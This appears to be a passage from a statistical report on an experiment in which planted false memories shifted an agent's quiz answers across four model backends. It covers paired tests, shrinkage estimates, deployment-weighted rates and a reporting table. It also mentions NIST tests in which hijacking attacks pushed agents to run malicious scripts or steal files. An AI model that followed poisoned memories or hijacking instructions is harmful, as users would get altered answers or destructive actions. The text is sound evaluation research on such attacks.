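With four backends, the statistic has 3 degrees of freedom and would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. The observed value is 102, which is far too large to attribute to chance. Dividing it by 5.6, to allow for the worst overlap between questions that Llewellyn and colleagues found, still leaves 18. Without Phi3-14B, the other three backends give 24 on 2 degrees of freedom, so the result doesn't depend only on that model.

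This test wrongly treats the four sets of answers as if they came from different questions, when every backend answered the same 266. Some questions may be easy to shift for every model, perhaps because the false statement was especially plausible. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the backends question by question. Bowyer and colleagues point out that pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, since whatever makes a question hard for both models cancels out.

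For two backends, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the questions on which exactly one backend changed its answer, and tests whether these are split evenly between the two. Cochran's Q extends the test to four backends. Both tests require a record of which answers changed, and Sakib and Das published only totals. The totals still set limits on Q. It would be 94 if no two backends ever changed their answer to the same question and 128 if the changes overlapped as much as possible, and either value rules out equal rates.

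The same reasoning works for each pair of neighbors in the ranking.

| Comparison | Changed answers | McNemar p-value, whatever the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3-14B and Gemma2-9B | 57 and 20 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma2-9B and GPT-4o mini | 20 and 5 | 0.004 or less |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini | 5 and 1 | between 0.12 and 0.22 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two true rates were equal. The data distinguish Phi3-14B from Gemma2-9B, and Gemma2-9B from the two GPT models, but they don't establish that GPT-5.4 mini is more stable than GPT-4o mini. These tests can't show whether the false memories caused the differences or some backends were just less stable than others, so a control run is needed.

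### Estimating small cells without merging them

When cells are small, a hierarchical model offers a compromise between reporting each cell alone, with an interval so wide that it is of little use, and merging the cells, which hides their differences. The model gives each cell its own rate but assumes that the rates in a group are similar to some degree, which it estimates from the data. Each cell's estimate is therefore based partly on data from the other cells.

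The UK's AI Security Institute recommends such models because evaluation data normally have several levels (repeated answers within questions, questions within domains, and several models on the same tasks), and analysts often overlook this structure. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues describe for grouped questions, the estimate for a cell with *x* changes in *n* questions is

(*x* + *d* · μ)/(*n* + *d*)

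where μ is the mean rate of the group and *d* measures how alike its cells are. The formula works as if the experimenter had asked *d* extra questions and found the group's mean rate on them.

Phi3-14B had 20 changes in 58 cybersecurity questions, a raw rate of 34.48%. With its overall rate of 21.4% as μ and, for illustration, *d* = 50, the estimate is (20 + 10.7)/108, or 28%. With ten times as many questions and the same raw rate, the estimate would be 33%, because μ has less influence on a larger cell. Shrinking extreme rates this way is sensible because the highest of twelve rates is probably highest partly through luck, and a repeat of the experiment would probably give a lower figure.

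Shrinkage estimates depend on the choice of group. Shrinking GPT-5.4 mini's 0 of 58 toward that backend's own mean gives 0.2%, while shrinking it toward the pooled 7.80% gives 3.6%. The second estimate makes little sense, because the backend changed only one of its other 208 answers. A statistical model of these data should therefore have a separate level for backends. However, four backends are too few to show reliably how much backends vary, so the model's predictions for a fifth would be very uncertain.

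When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only the Bayesian method that modeled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. Hierarchical models need more assumptions than simple averages, as NIST notes, but they provide some ways to check those assumptions. They can also reveal differences between tasks that have the same average. In NIST's analysis, a set of language models scored about 83% on each of two kinds of reasoning problem. On problems about small tables of data, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, the questions were closer in difficulty and the language models were less consistent on each one.

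### When pooling is sound

Pooling makes sense when the weights describe a real mix of uses. Engineers call such a mix an operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use it to combine results from narrow subjects into a figure for a domain, and results from domains into a figure for the whole model. If a share *w*ⱼ of actual use falls in cell *j*, the rate for that deployment is

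Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · *r*ⱼ

Suppose a company sends 80% of its questions to GPT-5.4 mini and 20% to Phi3-14B, with the same mix of subjects as in the experiment. Its pooled rate would be 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 21.4%, or 4.6%. With the shares reversed, it would be 17.2%. If the 20% sent to Phi3-14B were all cybersecurity questions and GPT-5.4 mini handled the other two subjects, it would be 7.3%. To calculate these figures, the company needs the rate for each cell, which it can't work out from a pooled rate. It must also state the weights and where they came from, so that others can substitute their own.

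Even a correctly weighted average can mislead anyone who asks more than one question. Suppose users are split evenly among the four backends, and each asks ten questions with a false memory in place. At the pooled rate of 7.80% per question, the chance that none of a user's answers change would be 0.922^10, or 44%. But the chances for the four backends are 96%, 83%, 46% and 9%, which average 58%. More users see no change than the pooled rate implies because the changed answers are concentrated among users of Phi3-14B, 91% of whom would see at least one.

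This calculation assumes that the ten questions are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same assumption, so they restrict their method to tasks that each start in a new session with nothing remembered. An agent with memory doesn't meet that condition, so their uncertainty estimates don't apply to it, although their weighting still does.

Weights may need to reflect harm as well as frequency. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes attacks that tried to make an agent carry out five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script or stealing and deleting a user's files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the damage a success would do differed greatly between tasks. NIST therefore suggests analyzing each task separately as well as reporting the average. A changed quiz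 answer does about the same harm in any domain, so severity matters less for Sakib and Das than for tests of agents that act.

The other good reason to pool is that the cells are too small to interpret alone. GPT-5.4 mini changed 0, 1 and 0 answers in the three domains, and those counts don't suggest that its rates differ between domains. Combining them into 1 of 266 lowers the upper limit on its rate from 6.2% for cybersecurity alone to 2.1% for all three. The experimenter should then say which cells went into the total, why they seemed similar enough to combine, and that so few changes could not have revealed a moderate difference between them. Small cells don't justify merging backends here, because the backends' rates clearly differ. They don't justify merging different agents either, since the averages over OpenClaw and HERMES matched neither agent.

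### A reporting table for the June 2026 experiment

A pooled rate is harmless when it appears next to the numbers used to calculate it. The counts for each backend are the most useful, since readers can calculate rates, intervals and their own weighted averages from them. An experimenter can also show how much the pooled rate depends on each backend by recalculating it with one backend left out at a time.

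For readers who want a summary other than an average, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the worst case in a set of test prompts, or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, while allowing for the uncertainty in each prompt's rate. The same approach works for cells. Five of Sakib and Das's twelve cells have an observed rate above 5%. If every possible rate is treated as equally likely before the data are seen, the expected number of cells with a true rate above 5% is about six. The difference comes mostly from Gemma2-9B in machine learning, where the observed rate of 4.55% is just below the threshold.

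The table below gives the values available from the published figures and marks those that are missing. The 95% Wilson intervals treat all answers as independent, an assumption that is especially doubtful in the last column, where the same questions appear four times. For the number of right answers lost, the table gives the bounds calculated earlier from the clean-run accuracies.

| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4o mini | Gemma2-9B | Phi3-14B | All four, pooled |
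|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | 1 of 266 | 5 of 266 | 20 of 266 | 57 of 266 | 83 of 1,064 |
| Answer-shift rate | 0.4% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 21.4% | 7.8% |
| 95% interval | 0.07% to 2.1% | 0.8% to 4.3% | 4.9% to 11.3% | 16.9% to 26.7% | 6.3% to 9.6% |
| Lowest domain rate | 0% (cybersecurity, networking) | 0.9% (machine learning) | 4.5% (machine learning) | 17.3% (machine learning) | 5.9% (machine learning) |
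| Highest domain rate | 0.9% (machine learning) | 3.1% (networking) | 10.2% (networking) | 34.5% (cybersecurity) | 11.2% (cybersecurity) |
| Right answers lost | 0 to 1 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 20 | 15 to 57 | 18 to 83 |
| Pooled rate without this backend | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 3.3% | – |
| Rerun shift rate | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Share of questions with a false memory retrieved | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
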